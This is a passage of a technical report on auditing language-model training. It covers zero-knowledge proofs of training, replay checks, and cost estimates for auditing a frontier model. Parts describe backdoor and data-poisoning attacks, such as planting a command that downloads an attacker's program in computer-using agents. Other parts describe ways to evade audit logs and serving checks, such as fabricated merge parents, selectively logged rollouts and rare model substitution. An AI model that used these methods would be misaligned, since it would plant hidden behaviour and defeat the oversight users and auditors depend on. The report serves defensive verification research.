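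Softmax, which language models use to weigh earlier tokens against each other, is harder. It takes the exponential of every score in a list and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. A table of every possible score and its exponential would be enormous. Liao and colleagues instead split each score into digits, using the fact that exponentials multiply when their inputs add. For example,

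e⁻³⁷ = e⁻³⁰ × e⁻⁷

so a table for the tens and a table for the units, with ten entries each, replace a table of 100. Their system uses five digits with 65,536 possible values each. That takes five manageable tables, where a single table would need 2⁸⁰ entries.

The number of scores also grows with the square of the text's length. For 512 tokens, one attention head (one of the parallel units that compare tokens) produces 262,144 scores in each layer. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured proving times for the main operations of four language models and found that softmax accounted for 56% to 64% of the total. The large matrix multiplications outside attention took only four to six seconds of the 41 to 59 second total.

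All of this assumes that the model was trained in whole-number arithmetic. A model already trained in BF16 will have slightly different weights from those the equations give. The developer must either train with the proof system's arithmetic from the start or use a proof that allows a tolerance.

### Folding many steps into one proof

If the developer proved every training step separately, the auditor would have to check a very large number of proofs. Recursion combines them into one. Suppose one proof shows that a correct step leads from checkpoint 0 to checkpoint 1, and a second shows the same for the step from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 2. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the developer can write it as equations too. The developer then proves that both proofs are valid and that the checkpoint that ends the first step has the same hash as the checkpoint that starts the second.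 The auditor needs to check only this new proof, which covers both steps.

Akgül and colleagues fold the proofs in their fine-tuning system, VFT, in this way. Each step's proof is 220 KB and takes 7.6 milliseconds to check, so 10,000 of them would take up 2.2 GB and need 76 seconds of checking. Merging them in pairs leaves one proof after 14 rounds, because 2¹⁴ is more than 10,000. That proof is 2.6 MB, and an ordinary laptop checks it in 0.13 seconds. The folding took 8.7 minutes on four graphics processors. Recursion saves the auditor time, but the developer must still prove all 10,000 steps first, which would take almost two days at 16.8 seconds per step.

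Sun and colleagues reduce the developer's work by proving similar operations together. Training repeats the same matrix multiplications in every layer and at every step. Because zkDL has the developer commit to the values on either side of each ReLU, the developer can stack these operations in any order and prove them all at once. Stacking N copies of an operation lengthens the proof by an amount proportional to the logarithm of N, whereas separate proofs would take N times the space. The developer still has to commit to the intermediate values from every step in the stack.

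### From 1,000 weights to ten million

The first practical protocol for proving training, by Garg and colleagues in 2023, covered only logistic regression. This model multiplies each input by its own weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The table gives the resource requirements that Liang and colleagues list for this protocol and two systems from 2024. The figures for logistic regression are for a training run, and the others are for a single training step.

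| System | Model | Weights | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for commitments | 350 MB | 30 s |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | 328 s | 9 KB | 0.006 s |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* repeated the logistic regression task with its rounding log. Training and auditing took seven seconds, and the log took up 106 KB. The auditor must see the data and repeat the training. Garg and colleagues' protocol requires neither, but this privacy takes much more computation, even for a model with 1,000 weights.

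Sun and colleagues moved to neural networks later in 2023. They trained an eight-layer network with just over 10 million weights on CIFAR-10, using batches of 64 images. Their program, written for graphics processors, proved each update in less than a second.

Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, took about 15 minutes per step for a network of nearly the same size, with only 16 images in each batch. Its time and zkDL's differ by a factor of about 900, but they are not directly comparable because Kaizen's network, VGG-11, is convolutional. It applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so it performs much more arithmetic for each weight. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to proving time, even for networks that work on the same images.

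Proving extra conditions can add even more time. Confidential-DPproof, another 2024 system, also proves that the developer added enough random noise during training to protect individual records. According to Liang and colleagues, this took 100 hours for a logistic regression model with 41,000 weights. The auditor has to stay online throughout and gets no proof that it can show to anyone else.

### A run of 100,000 steps

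Kaizen's proving time gives a rough idea of what a longer run would take:

882 seconds × 100,000 steps = 88.2 million seconds

This is about 2.8 years, not counting the time for commitments. The run is also small, since with 16 images per step the network would see 1.6 million images, or 32 passes through CIFAR-10.

OPEN-1B trained for 80,957 steps and has about 160 times as many weights. If proving time grew only in proportion to the weights, its run would take about 360 years to prove at Kaizen's speed. Even this estimate is too low, because each of OPEN-1B's main steps covered 4.72 million tokens, compared with 16 small images for Kaizen.

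Better methods could cut these times considerably. After training, the developer has every checkpoint and can prove many steps in parallel. A thousand machines would finish the 100,000-step proof in about a day, though the total computation would still be 24,500 machine-hours. If zkDL's speed of one second per step carried over to this run, a single machine would need 28 hours instead of 2.8 years. Language models would benefit most from faster handling of softmax.

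A developer could also prove only some of the steps. Xia and colleagues describe VeriML, a 2021 system in which the developer commits to every iteration and then proves a random selection of them. Proving 1% of Kaizen's steps would take ten days instead of 2.8 years. But a single false step would probably go undetected, so this method gives up the main advantage of a complete proof.

The ratio of proving time to ordinary training time is a better measure than the number of years. For the VGG-11 task, *Optimistic Verifiable Training* reports training and auditing times of six seconds, about 1/150 of Kaizen's proving time for one step. Even if proving became a hundred times faster, it would still take longer than replaying the training.

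### Proving adapter fine-tuning

With LoRA, the developer only has to prove that it correctly updated the small added matrices, called adapters, rather than every weight. But it still has to prove that it ran each example correctly through the whole frozen network and passed the error signals correctly back to the adapters.

Liao and colleagues tested this on six language models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Their system, which later work calls VeriLoRA, ran on one A100 processor. The table shows the results for one training step on a single example, for the fastest and slowest models.

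| | LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion weights | OPT, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Proving | 122 s | 249 s |
| Creating the commitments | 156 s | 554 s |
| Size of the commitments | 136 MB | 233 MB |
| Checking | 1.9 s | 3.7 s |

These figures are impressive for models a thousand times larger than Kaizen's, but the tests made the task easier. The adapters changed only one matrix in each layer, and the updates used plain gradient descent, without Adam's running averages. The output is also a set of proofs for all the steps rather than a single folded proof.

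Suppose a customer has 10,000 training examples and wants proof that the developer trained the OPT model on them for one pass. At 803 seconds per example, one processor would need 93 days to produce the proofs. The commitments would take 2.3 TB, and the auditor would need more than ten hours to check the proofs. The developer could reduce this by reusing the commitments to the frozen weights, which don't change between steps.

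VeriLoRA's protocol also lists no proof that the batch was drawn from a committed dataset, only proofs for the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. A valid proof therefore shows only that an update followed from some batch, and the auditor needs a further proof that this batch came from the declared data.

VFT includes this connection. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to the dataset, the starting model and the recipe. Each step's proof then shows that

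- the batch belongs to the committed dataset;
- the batch follows the declared sampling rule;
- the losses and gradients are correct within stated error limits;
- the adapters' weights and Adam's running averages follow from the previous step.

The auditor can recalculate the order of the examples from a public seed. Alternatively, the developer can hide which examples it used and prove only that they came from the dataset, which adds 6.4% to the proving time. The system can also enforce limits on types of data. In one test, Akgül and colleagues capped medical examples at 5% of each pass, and the auditor could verify the cap without seeing any of them.

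Reported proving times averaged 16.8 seconds per step for smaller adapters and 31.2 seconds for larger ones, with examples of up to 2,048 tokens. A laptop checked the final proof, which was about 4 MB, in less than 0.2 seconds. The approximations needed for the proof raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

These times need independent confirmation. At the standard setting of 64 examples per batch, 16.8 seconds is about 0.26 seconds per example. VeriLoRA's fastest result was more than 400 times slower, even excluding commitment time. Akgül and colleagues used a server with two to four graphics processors, but that can explain only a small part of the gap. Their list of fine-tuning settings doesn't include the base model or the number of weights, so a much smaller model could be another reason.

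A more serious possibility is that their equations leave out multiplication by the frozen weights, which is most of the computation in a large model. Their formula for the number of equations has terms for the adapters and for attention, but none for these multiplications. If the equations do leave them out, the developer could supply false results for them. Xia and colleagues note in their comparison of audit methods that such a proof is sound only if the equations cover the complete computation.

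VFT also brings back the tolerance that caused problems for proof-of-learning. Its formula allows each updated weight to differ from the exact result by the sum of the error limits for softmax and rounding, and the default softmax limit alone is 0.003. Adam typically moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and the learning rate for adapters is often about 0.0001 to 0.0003. Taken literally, the formula would accept a false update at least ten times larger than an honest one.

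When Akgül and colleagues changed the learning rate and one of Adam's constants, the proof failed immediately. This is a useful test of the settings, which the proof compares exactly with the declared recipe. A better test of the weakness created by the tolerance would be an attack that keeps the declared settings and alters the weights within that tolerance.

### A proof of a model's score

Liang and colleagues present zkLLMPoT as an efficient "proof of training" for language models. In Peng and colleagues' terms, it is a proof of testing. The procedure has four stages:

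1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the model's average loss on a text.
2. The developer commits to the finished weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts.
4. The developer proves the committed model's score on those texts without revealing the weights.

The order stops the developer from adapting the model to the test. But the equations cover only a forward pass through the finished model. They include no gradients, updates or training data, so the proving time doesn't depend on the length of the training run.

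The reported times are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. They cover selected operations for a text of 512 tokens. The researchers timed these operations separately, on artificial data with the right dimensions, and added up the results. They estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes. Committing to the smaller models' weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds, though the developer can reuse this commitment for later tests.

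Liang and colleagues compare these times with Kaizen's and conclude that zkLLMPoT certifies a much larger model in less time. The comparison is misleading for anyone who wants to know where the weights came from, because of the two systems, only Kaizen proves a training step.

A proven score can still be useful. Liang and colleagues cite research in which further training on biomedical text reduced a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. If a developer claimed to have trained a model this way, an auditor could confirm that the committed model had improved by about that much. But many different biomedical collections could produce the same improvement, and the developer could have added any amount of other data. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of a model's provenance.

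### What would remain uncertain with a perfect proof

If researchers solved all these problems, a developer could prove a complete training run exactly and at little expense. The proof would show that the declared computation leads from the committed data to the committed weights. It would rule out skipped batches, undeclared batches and weights edited between steps. Any spot check would give much weaker evidence that no insider had made a secret edit and no intruder had changed a checkpoint.

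The auditor still wouldn't know what was in the dataset, because zero knowledge hides everything except the commitment. To learn more, the auditor must either see the data or ask for proofs of particular facts about it, such as VFT's limit on medical examples. Those proofs depend on labels attached to the examples. If the developer labels a medical record as general text, or gives a pirated book an approved licence code, the proof will still be valid even though the description is false. Even a full and honest description would not show that the data is harmless.

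A developer could also train many models with different seeds and prove only the run it liked best. Each run would be genuine, so soundness doesn't prevent this. Publishing the commitments before training helps only if the developer hasn't already tried the seeds in private. Deriving seeds from the data, as Choi and colleagues do, narrows the choice without removing it. VFT's private sampling makes this selection harder to control because the order of the examples depends on a number the developer never reveals.

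Someone has to audit the program that turns training into equations, as with the code inside a trusted execution environment. If a programmer left out the limit on the remainder in the rounding example, the developer could prove almost any new weight, and the auditor's software would accept the proof as valid.

A proof of training doesn't cover deployment. If the developer offers the model only through an online service, it needs separate proofs of inference to show that the answers come from the committed weights.

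VFT's proof of fine-tuning begins with the hash of a finished base model, and VeriLoRA also takes the frozen base weights as given, so neither proof covers how the base model was trained. A backdoor already in those weights could survive a fine-tuning run with a valid proof, and it could also survive AFTUNE's checks. Ruling that out by the same method would require proving the pretraining as well, where every weight changes at every step and adapters no longer reduce the work.

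## Small alterations: 250 poisoned documents against a spot check

To rule out a backdoor in a base model, an audit of pretraining has to detect even the smallest change that could plant one. The best-known estimate of that size comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, in which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

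### The 2025 experiment

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per weight, and also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. Each contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

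To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 with the trigger means the text is noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 for every model size by the end of training.

The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. That is 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier research assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

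The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other tests. In one, a Pythia model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, fine-tuned chat models learned to comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

However, the backdoor in the pretraining result does little harm. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the tests used "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives post-training, or whether more complex behaviour takes more poisoned documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

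### Harmful behaviour takes more documents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both open questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent issue a command to download and run an attacker's program.

Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data, about half a million documents for the largest model, created a backdoor that survived post-training. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it did so on 10.5%. With 250 poisoned documents, the rate was zero at every model size. With 2,500, it reached 1.4% for the largest model.

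The results for smaller amounts of poison come from single runs and vary widely. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the three models reached 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, in order of size. In these runs, 250 documents were too few to create a harmful backdoor, but the experiments don't establish how many are needed. At the 0.1% rate, larger models were consistently more vulnerable, but nobody has published such a test on a frontier model.

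*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar threshold for fine-tuning. In 161 runs on a model with 4 billion weights, the backdoor never worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

Detecting 250 poisoned documents is therefore a hard test for an auditor. Half a million scattered over a run like OPEN-1B's would affect nearly every step, so a single exact check would probably expose them.

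### Undeclared documents and approximate replay

Suppose an insider adds 250 documents to the pretraining data and leaves them out of the log. Choi and colleagues' memorization test can't detect added data, so the auditor has to replay part of the training and compare the weights within a tolerance.

The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested on GPT-2 was about 25 million tokens in one interval. The 250 poisoned documents together would be a sixtieth of that, and a single document would be 0.0003% of the interval.

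Checking single steps would give the auditor a better chance. In Suliman and colleagues' BF16 tests, replacing one example out of 100 changed the update by about one to ten times the honest error. If this effect is inversely proportional to batch size, replacing one document in a GPT-2 batch of about 300 would change the update by about a third to three times the honest error. In an OPEN-1B step, which holds about 2,800 documents of this length, the change would be well below the honest error.

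This is a rough estimate from small networks, and random tokens may affect the weights more than ordinary text does. But it suggests that adding one document to a large batch would rarely change the weights by more than the tolerance. Replaying more steps afterward might not help, because rounding differences grow along with the document's effect.

### Undeclared documents and exact replay

With exact replay, even one extra document changes the hash of the weights, so the auditor will find it if the check covers the step that used it. The chance of detection depends on where the insider put the documents. The table compares an auditor who checks 1% of the steps with one who replays 1% of OPEN-1B's intervals, or eight out of 810.

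| Where the 250 documents are | False steps | Detection, 1% of steps | Detection, 1% of intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one step | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Two or three in each of 100 steps, filling one interval | 100 | 63% | 1% |
| One in each of 250 steps, all in different intervals | 250 | 92% | 95% |

The first case may not produce a working backdoor. In the Pythia tests, models needed more poisoned examples when those examples made up a large part of each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor requires a certain number of separate training updates on poisoned data. The second case includes 100 such updates, but an auditor who checks whole intervals still has only a 1% chance of finding any of them.

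A mismatch proves that the log is false, but it doesn't identify the backdoor. The missing documents aren't in the log, so the auditor would have to get them from the developer or look for the backdoored behaviour in the model.

### When the poisoned documents are in the declared data

An outsider can post the 250 documents on the web and wait for a developer to collect them. The developer hashes, trains on and declares them along with the rest of its dataset. Every record is true, so an exact replay of the whole run would match the records, and a zero-knowledge proof or a signed statement from trusted hardware would be valid. A dishonest developer could get the same result by putting the documents in its own declared data.

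Donaghy and colleagues cite the 2025 experiment to explain why earlier auditing schemes can't rule out backdoors. Their exact replay can rule out only those backdoors planted through documents missing from the published dataset.

A true record still establishes which dataset was used, so an auditor can search it. But if 250 of OPEN-1B's 332 million documents were poisoned, that would be only about one in 1.3 million. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would produce about 332,000 false alarms.

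The filter also has to find most of the poisoned documents. Going by the 2025 experiment, in which 100 poisoned documents failed, it would have to remove at least 150 of the 250, or 96% if the attacker posted 2,500. Random tokens may be easy to recognise, but Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were ordinary prose, such as notes on a software change, that stated what the agent should do when the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a response to a prompt that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for that prompt would find nothing.

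### Tracing a behaviour back to its source

The search becomes much easier once someone has seen the backdoor triggered. If the trigger is a rare phrase, an ordinary text search will list every document that contains it. The log also records when the model trained on each one.

If the trigger is unclear or the documents don't share its wording, the auditor needs a method that estimates which training examples influenced a response. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes one such method for malicious code. The method groups training files by their estimated influence, discards the groups unconnected to the malicious output, and repeats this until few files remain.

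Such methods have had mixed results. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested several on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 250 of them poisoned. Its own method, which uses the model's internal representations, found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision, while methods based on gradients did poorly.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports much weaker results for tracing conditional backdoors. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the methods in one comparison scored between 0.09 and 0.30, and a random ranking scored 0.105. At best, about a third of the examples in the top 5% were poisoned.

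Both studies looked for poison in small fine-tuning sets, where it made up a far larger share of the data than in the pretraining case. Even a method that ranked 99.99% of OPEN-1B's clean documents below every poisoned one would leave about 33,000 clean documents to rule out.

The auditor can test a list of suspect documents by removing them and training again. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* does this in fine-tuning, with the same seed and settings. Bitwise reproducible training would remove hardware noise from the comparison. But if the suspect documents are scattered through pretraining, the auditor would have to repeat nearly the whole run.

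*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason for some optimism. It considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. During training, the model then has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. An auditor with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat that training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore can't poison labels in this way to plant a rule that is easy to install but infeasible to reconstruct.

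The proof assumes that the auditor knows the training procedure, which a true log would provide, and has a representative supply of labelled triggers. Finding the first trigger may be the hardest part.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Other ways of planting a backdoor can give the attacker cryptographic protection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results about this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Both concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and computationally feasible tests.

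The first result applies to any classifier, if secure digital signatures exist. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the answers can't find an input on which the original and altered models differ. The attacker can use a secret key to change the altered model's answer to any input by modifying that input slightly. This guarantee doesn't cover an auditor who inspects the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that such a backdoor can survive further training.

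The second result applies to auditors who have all the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of model built on random features. If certain mathematical problems, including some about high-dimensional lattices, are too hard to solve, as the proof assumes, then no feasible test can tell the altered model from a normal one. The attacker changes only the supposedly random numbers, as in the backdoor that Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa describe. The proof doesn't cover language models as companies train them now.

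Replaying the updates wouldn't expose this change. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore want the random numbers to come from the auditor, from the developer with a proof that it drew them correctly, or from several servers working together, at least one of which must be honest. Choi and colleagues' seed rule serves a similar purpose.

These controls suit a customer who specifies the training and pays someone else to run it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when the provider also contributes the expertise, as a frontier developer does when it designs its own training method.

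### Which records expose which change

The table summarizes these cases. "Yes" means the check would expose the change if the log, the hardware and the checking software work as intended.

| Record or check | Undeclared documents | Poisoned documents in the declared data | Manipulated random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the dataset | No | No | No |
| Approximate replay | Probably not | No | No |
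| Exact replay of a sample | Only if it includes an affected step | No | No |
| Exact replay or proof of every step | Yes | No | No |
| Random numbers regenerated from a seed the developer can't choose | No | No | Yes |
| Search of the declared data | No | Sometimes | No |

A search requires access to the text, which a company may refuse to give and which a zero-knowledge proof is designed to hide. A hash published before training is still useful if someone discovers the backdoor years later. A court could order the developer to open the dataset, and the hash would show whether the developer had since removed the poisoned documents.

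## Auditing a frontier model's full training history

An auditor checking the whole history of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, would have to follow its weights from their random start through pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any merging or compression, and then to the servers that answer customers. The hash of the weights at the end of each stage has to match the hash at the start of the next. At every stage the auditor wants to know whether the declared data could have produced the weights, whether anything else contributed, whether the developer deploys the same weights, and whether the data is harmless.

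Suppose the model has a trillion weights and its training took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the research institute Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Developers have released more capable models since Grok 4. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, set a new record on Epoch's capability index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). But a more capable model doesn't always take more computation to train, and Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5.

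An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, replaying 1% of the training takes

5 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds

or about 400 years on one processor. Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. On those figures, 1% would take about 280 years and cost $4.9 million. Epoch warns that its estimates rest on vague public statements by xAI.

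The table assumes that pretraining and reinforcement learning each took half of the operations. This split is a guess based on xAI's statement, reported in Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, that it used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, and generating a token takes another two. The table also assumes that fine-tuning covers 10 billion tokens and that an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent.

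| Stage | Tokens | Operations | Full replay on one H100 | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 42 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 20,000 years | $350 million |
| Fine-tuning | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 5 years | $83,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 20,000 years | $350 million |
| Merging or compression | Few or none | A few trillion | Minutes | Negligible |

### Pretraining

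The pretraining log would hold a hash of the dataset, the data order, the code, the settings, the seeds, a hash of the complete training state at every step, and regular checkpoints. A checkpoint commonly takes 14 bytes per weight: two for the working copy, four for a more precise copy, and four for each of Adam's two running averages. For a model with a trillion weights, one checkpoint is 14 TB and 1,000 of them take up 14 PB. The training text is much smaller. At four bytes per token, 42 trillion tokens take up about 170 TB, as much as 12 checkpoints.

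With 1,000 checkpoints, replaying the interval between one checkpoint and the next takes about 20 H100-years. Donaghy and colleagues want to recruit volunteers with one processor each for OPEN-1B, but such volunteers couldn't easily share this work, because the training state alone needs the memory of 175 H100s with 80 GB each.

If only one interval is false, an auditor who replays ten intervals pays about $3.5 million and has a 1% chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 95% would cost about $330 million.

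These figures assume the developer trained at normal speed, in which case the replay probably won't match exactly. Training so that it does match would, with the slowdown Donaghy and colleagues measured for OPEN-1B, raise the cost of a run like Grok 4's from $490 million to between $2.5 billion and $3.3 billion. Zero-knowledge proofs would take longer still. But if the auditor has to allow for hardware noise, they would almost certainly miss a poisoned document of 1,680 tokens among the 42 billion tokens in an interval.

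Spot checks can therefore give good evidence that the declared data produced most of what the model learned in pretraining. They give little evidence that nothing else contributed, and none that the 42 trillion tokens are harmless.

### Fine-tuning

A thousand H100s could replay all of the fine-tuning in about two days, so the auditor could check every step instead of a sample. The developer could seal its records before the audit, as in ReplayAudit.

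Xia and colleagues tested this on models with up to 14 billion weights. A trillion-weight model needs many processors at once, so the developer would also have to fix the order in which the processors combine their results. If it did, a full replay would show that no undeclared example or direct edit entered at this stage.

The origin of the examples would still be uncertain. Developers often have another model write training text, and Epoch AI lists this among the main uses of OpenAI's research computing. The log can contain every word of that text without any record of how the developer trained the model that wrote it.

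### Recording reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The updated model then makes the next attempts. The records of these attempts, called rollouts, are the training data. Shavit would like developers to commit to their training data before training starts, but he sees no obvious way to do this when the model produces the data during training.

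The developer could still commit in advance to the tasks, the scoring program, the tools and the starting weights, then hash each rollout as the model produced it. An auditor would have to check the generation of each rollout, its score and the resulting weight update.

The update is the easiest part to audit, because it is an ordinary training step once the text, the scores and the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens are available. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) reports that developers typically discard rollouts after each update, so they would first have to start keeping them. Storage is not an obstacle for text alone. At eight bytes for each token and its probability together, 31 trillion tokens take up about 250 TB, as much as 18 checkpoints.

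The same researchers found that training usually collapses when they rerun the original algorithm on archived rollouts. A replay that matched every bit would collapse only if the original run had. An approximate replay might collapse even if the original run didn't, so the auditor should start it from a checkpoint and keep it short.

Checking the generation is harder because developers usually generate text with one program and calculate updates with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs round and add numbers differently, so they give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights. The problem is worse in models that send each token to only a few of their many parts, because a tiny difference can change which parts process the token. If the replay picks one different token, all the text after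 it may differ too.

Exact replay is possible under strict conditions. *ScaleRLT* (2026) reproduced the probabilities bit for bit in all 167 test cases when the replay used the same low-level software and grouped the requests in the same way at every moment. The replay never matched exactly when the researchers switched between two versions of that software, or when they generated a request in a batch and replayed it alone. The log would therefore have to record which requests shared the processor and when each one finished. The tests used eight prompts, batches of at most eight, and an unusual type of model, so their conditions were very different from those of a frontier run.

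Developers have their own reason to remove the mismatch between training and inference. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the mismatch can destabilize training by itself. The paper's reference system, VeXact, eliminates it. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) cites a 2025 project that did the same with two existing programs, vLLM for generation and TorchTitan for training. If removing the mismatch becomes normal practice, auditors would benefit from work that developers already do for their own reasons.

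An auditor could also skip the regeneration, feed the logged text to the checkpoint and see whether the model would plausibly have written it. That is less work, but it wouldn't expose selective logging. A developer could generate 1,000 attempts at each task and log only the eight that push the model towards a hidden goal, and the check would miss this because the model did write all eight. To prevent this, the auditor would need a seed that fixes the random draws for each attempt and a rule for how many attempts the developer makes.

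### Tools that answer differently each time

Many of the tasks now involve tools. The model might search the web, run a program or edit files, and the results affect what it does next. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists reasons why the same action can give a different result later: web pages change, online services vary their responses, and session state carries over. Real websites also personalise content and limit automated visitors.

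*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) deals with this by recording every input that can vary, then re-running the rest. The method is meant for finding out why an AI agent failed, but training logs could record inputs the same way. The auditor would then give the model the recorded web page instead of the current one.

The text of the replies isn't enough if the model changed files or left programs running. *Belayer* (2026), a system for restarting interrupted training, saves the files and the state of running programs along with the text. Keeping all of this for an audit could take far more space than the rollouts. If the 31 trillion tokens came from a billion attempts and each needed 100 MB of saved files, the total would be 100 PB, about seven times the size of all the pretraining checkpoints.

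Each recorded reply must also match what the tool actually sent. The auditor can't check what a website sent last March, so a developer could write a false reply into the log and the replay would not detect it. Tool replies are in effect training data from outside the declared dataset. Someone who controls a website that the model visits could use them to plant text, much as an outsider can with pretraining documents.

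*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) presents a system for auditing training in a self-contained environment. The system adds every action and every update to a chain of hashes, then replays the environment from a recorded seed to confirm that each action had the logged result. The researchers state that their ledger doesn't certify the original training process or the state of the optimizer.

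The finished weights can't replace missing records either. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tries to infer from a model's weights whether its developer trained it on a given task. Tasks that the base model already handled well leave a weak trace, because the model had little left to learn from them.

The work on archived rollouts suggests a way to evade the log. Training the base model to imitate the rollouts in their original order, good and bad attempts alike, recovered the performance of the full reinforcement learning, and rollouts from the last few steps were often enough. A developer could therefore run reinforcement learning in secret on a copy of the model, then declare the resulting text as ordinary fine-tuning data. An exact replay of the fine-tuning would match the log, but the log would omit most of the computation that shaped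 the model's behaviour.

### Merging and compression

Developers sometimes merge models by averaging their weights. They need to log only the hashes of the parent models, each parent's share of the average and the hash of the result. The auditor can repeat the calculation in minutes.

This replay means little unless every parent has its own training log. Suppose a developer wants to release altered weights W and has an honestly trained model A. It can calculate a second parent

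B = 2W − A

and declare that W is the average of A and B. If a weight in A is 0.30 and the developer wants 0.24, it puts 0.18 in B. The average is exactly right for every weight, although B is only the difference that the developer needed. An unexplained parent gives the developer as much freedom as an unexplained edit.

Compression usually means rounding each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. At four bits each, a trillion weights take 500 GB. The auditor can repeat the rounding and compare hashes. If the method uses sample text to decide how to round, the log must include that text. The compressed model may behave slightly differently from the original, so safety tests should use the compressed version.

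Developers can also shrink a model by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the larger one. Distillation is a new training run, so it needs its own full log, and the declared data must include the larger model's outputs.

### From audited weights to served answers

The audit described so far ends with a hash of the model's weights, which anyone who downloads the weights can use to check their copy. Customers of an online service need other evidence that the answers come from the audited model. Trusted hardware could sign a statement of which weights each server loaded, if the developer runs the whole service on chips that support this.

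*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes random checks instead. The developer first commits to the weights. An auditor then sends requests that look like ordinary customer requests, and only after receiving the answers asks the developer to prove where they came from.

The proof has to allow for rounding differences. A model scores every possible token before choosing one. The developer records the scores from the real answer and proves how far they are from the scores the committed model would give in exact arithmetic, given the same preceding tokens. Rounding produces small, predictable distances, while a different model produces much larger ones. Less precise arithmetic spreads the distances out.

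In the paper's example, a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and a check on a false answer exposes it only 1% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching the provider, the auditor needs

log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000 requests

which is very few for a service that handles billions a day. Guo and colleagues report that the system slowed the service by only about 1%.

They assume that the provider cheats to save money, for example by substituting a smaller model, and they exclude attacks that cost the provider more. A developer with a hidden purpose might serve an altered model to one customer, or only when a certain phrase appears. If that affected one request in a million, detecting it would take about 300 million checks by the same calculation. The method is a good defence against a provider that cheats to save money, but it can't rule out a rare substitution.

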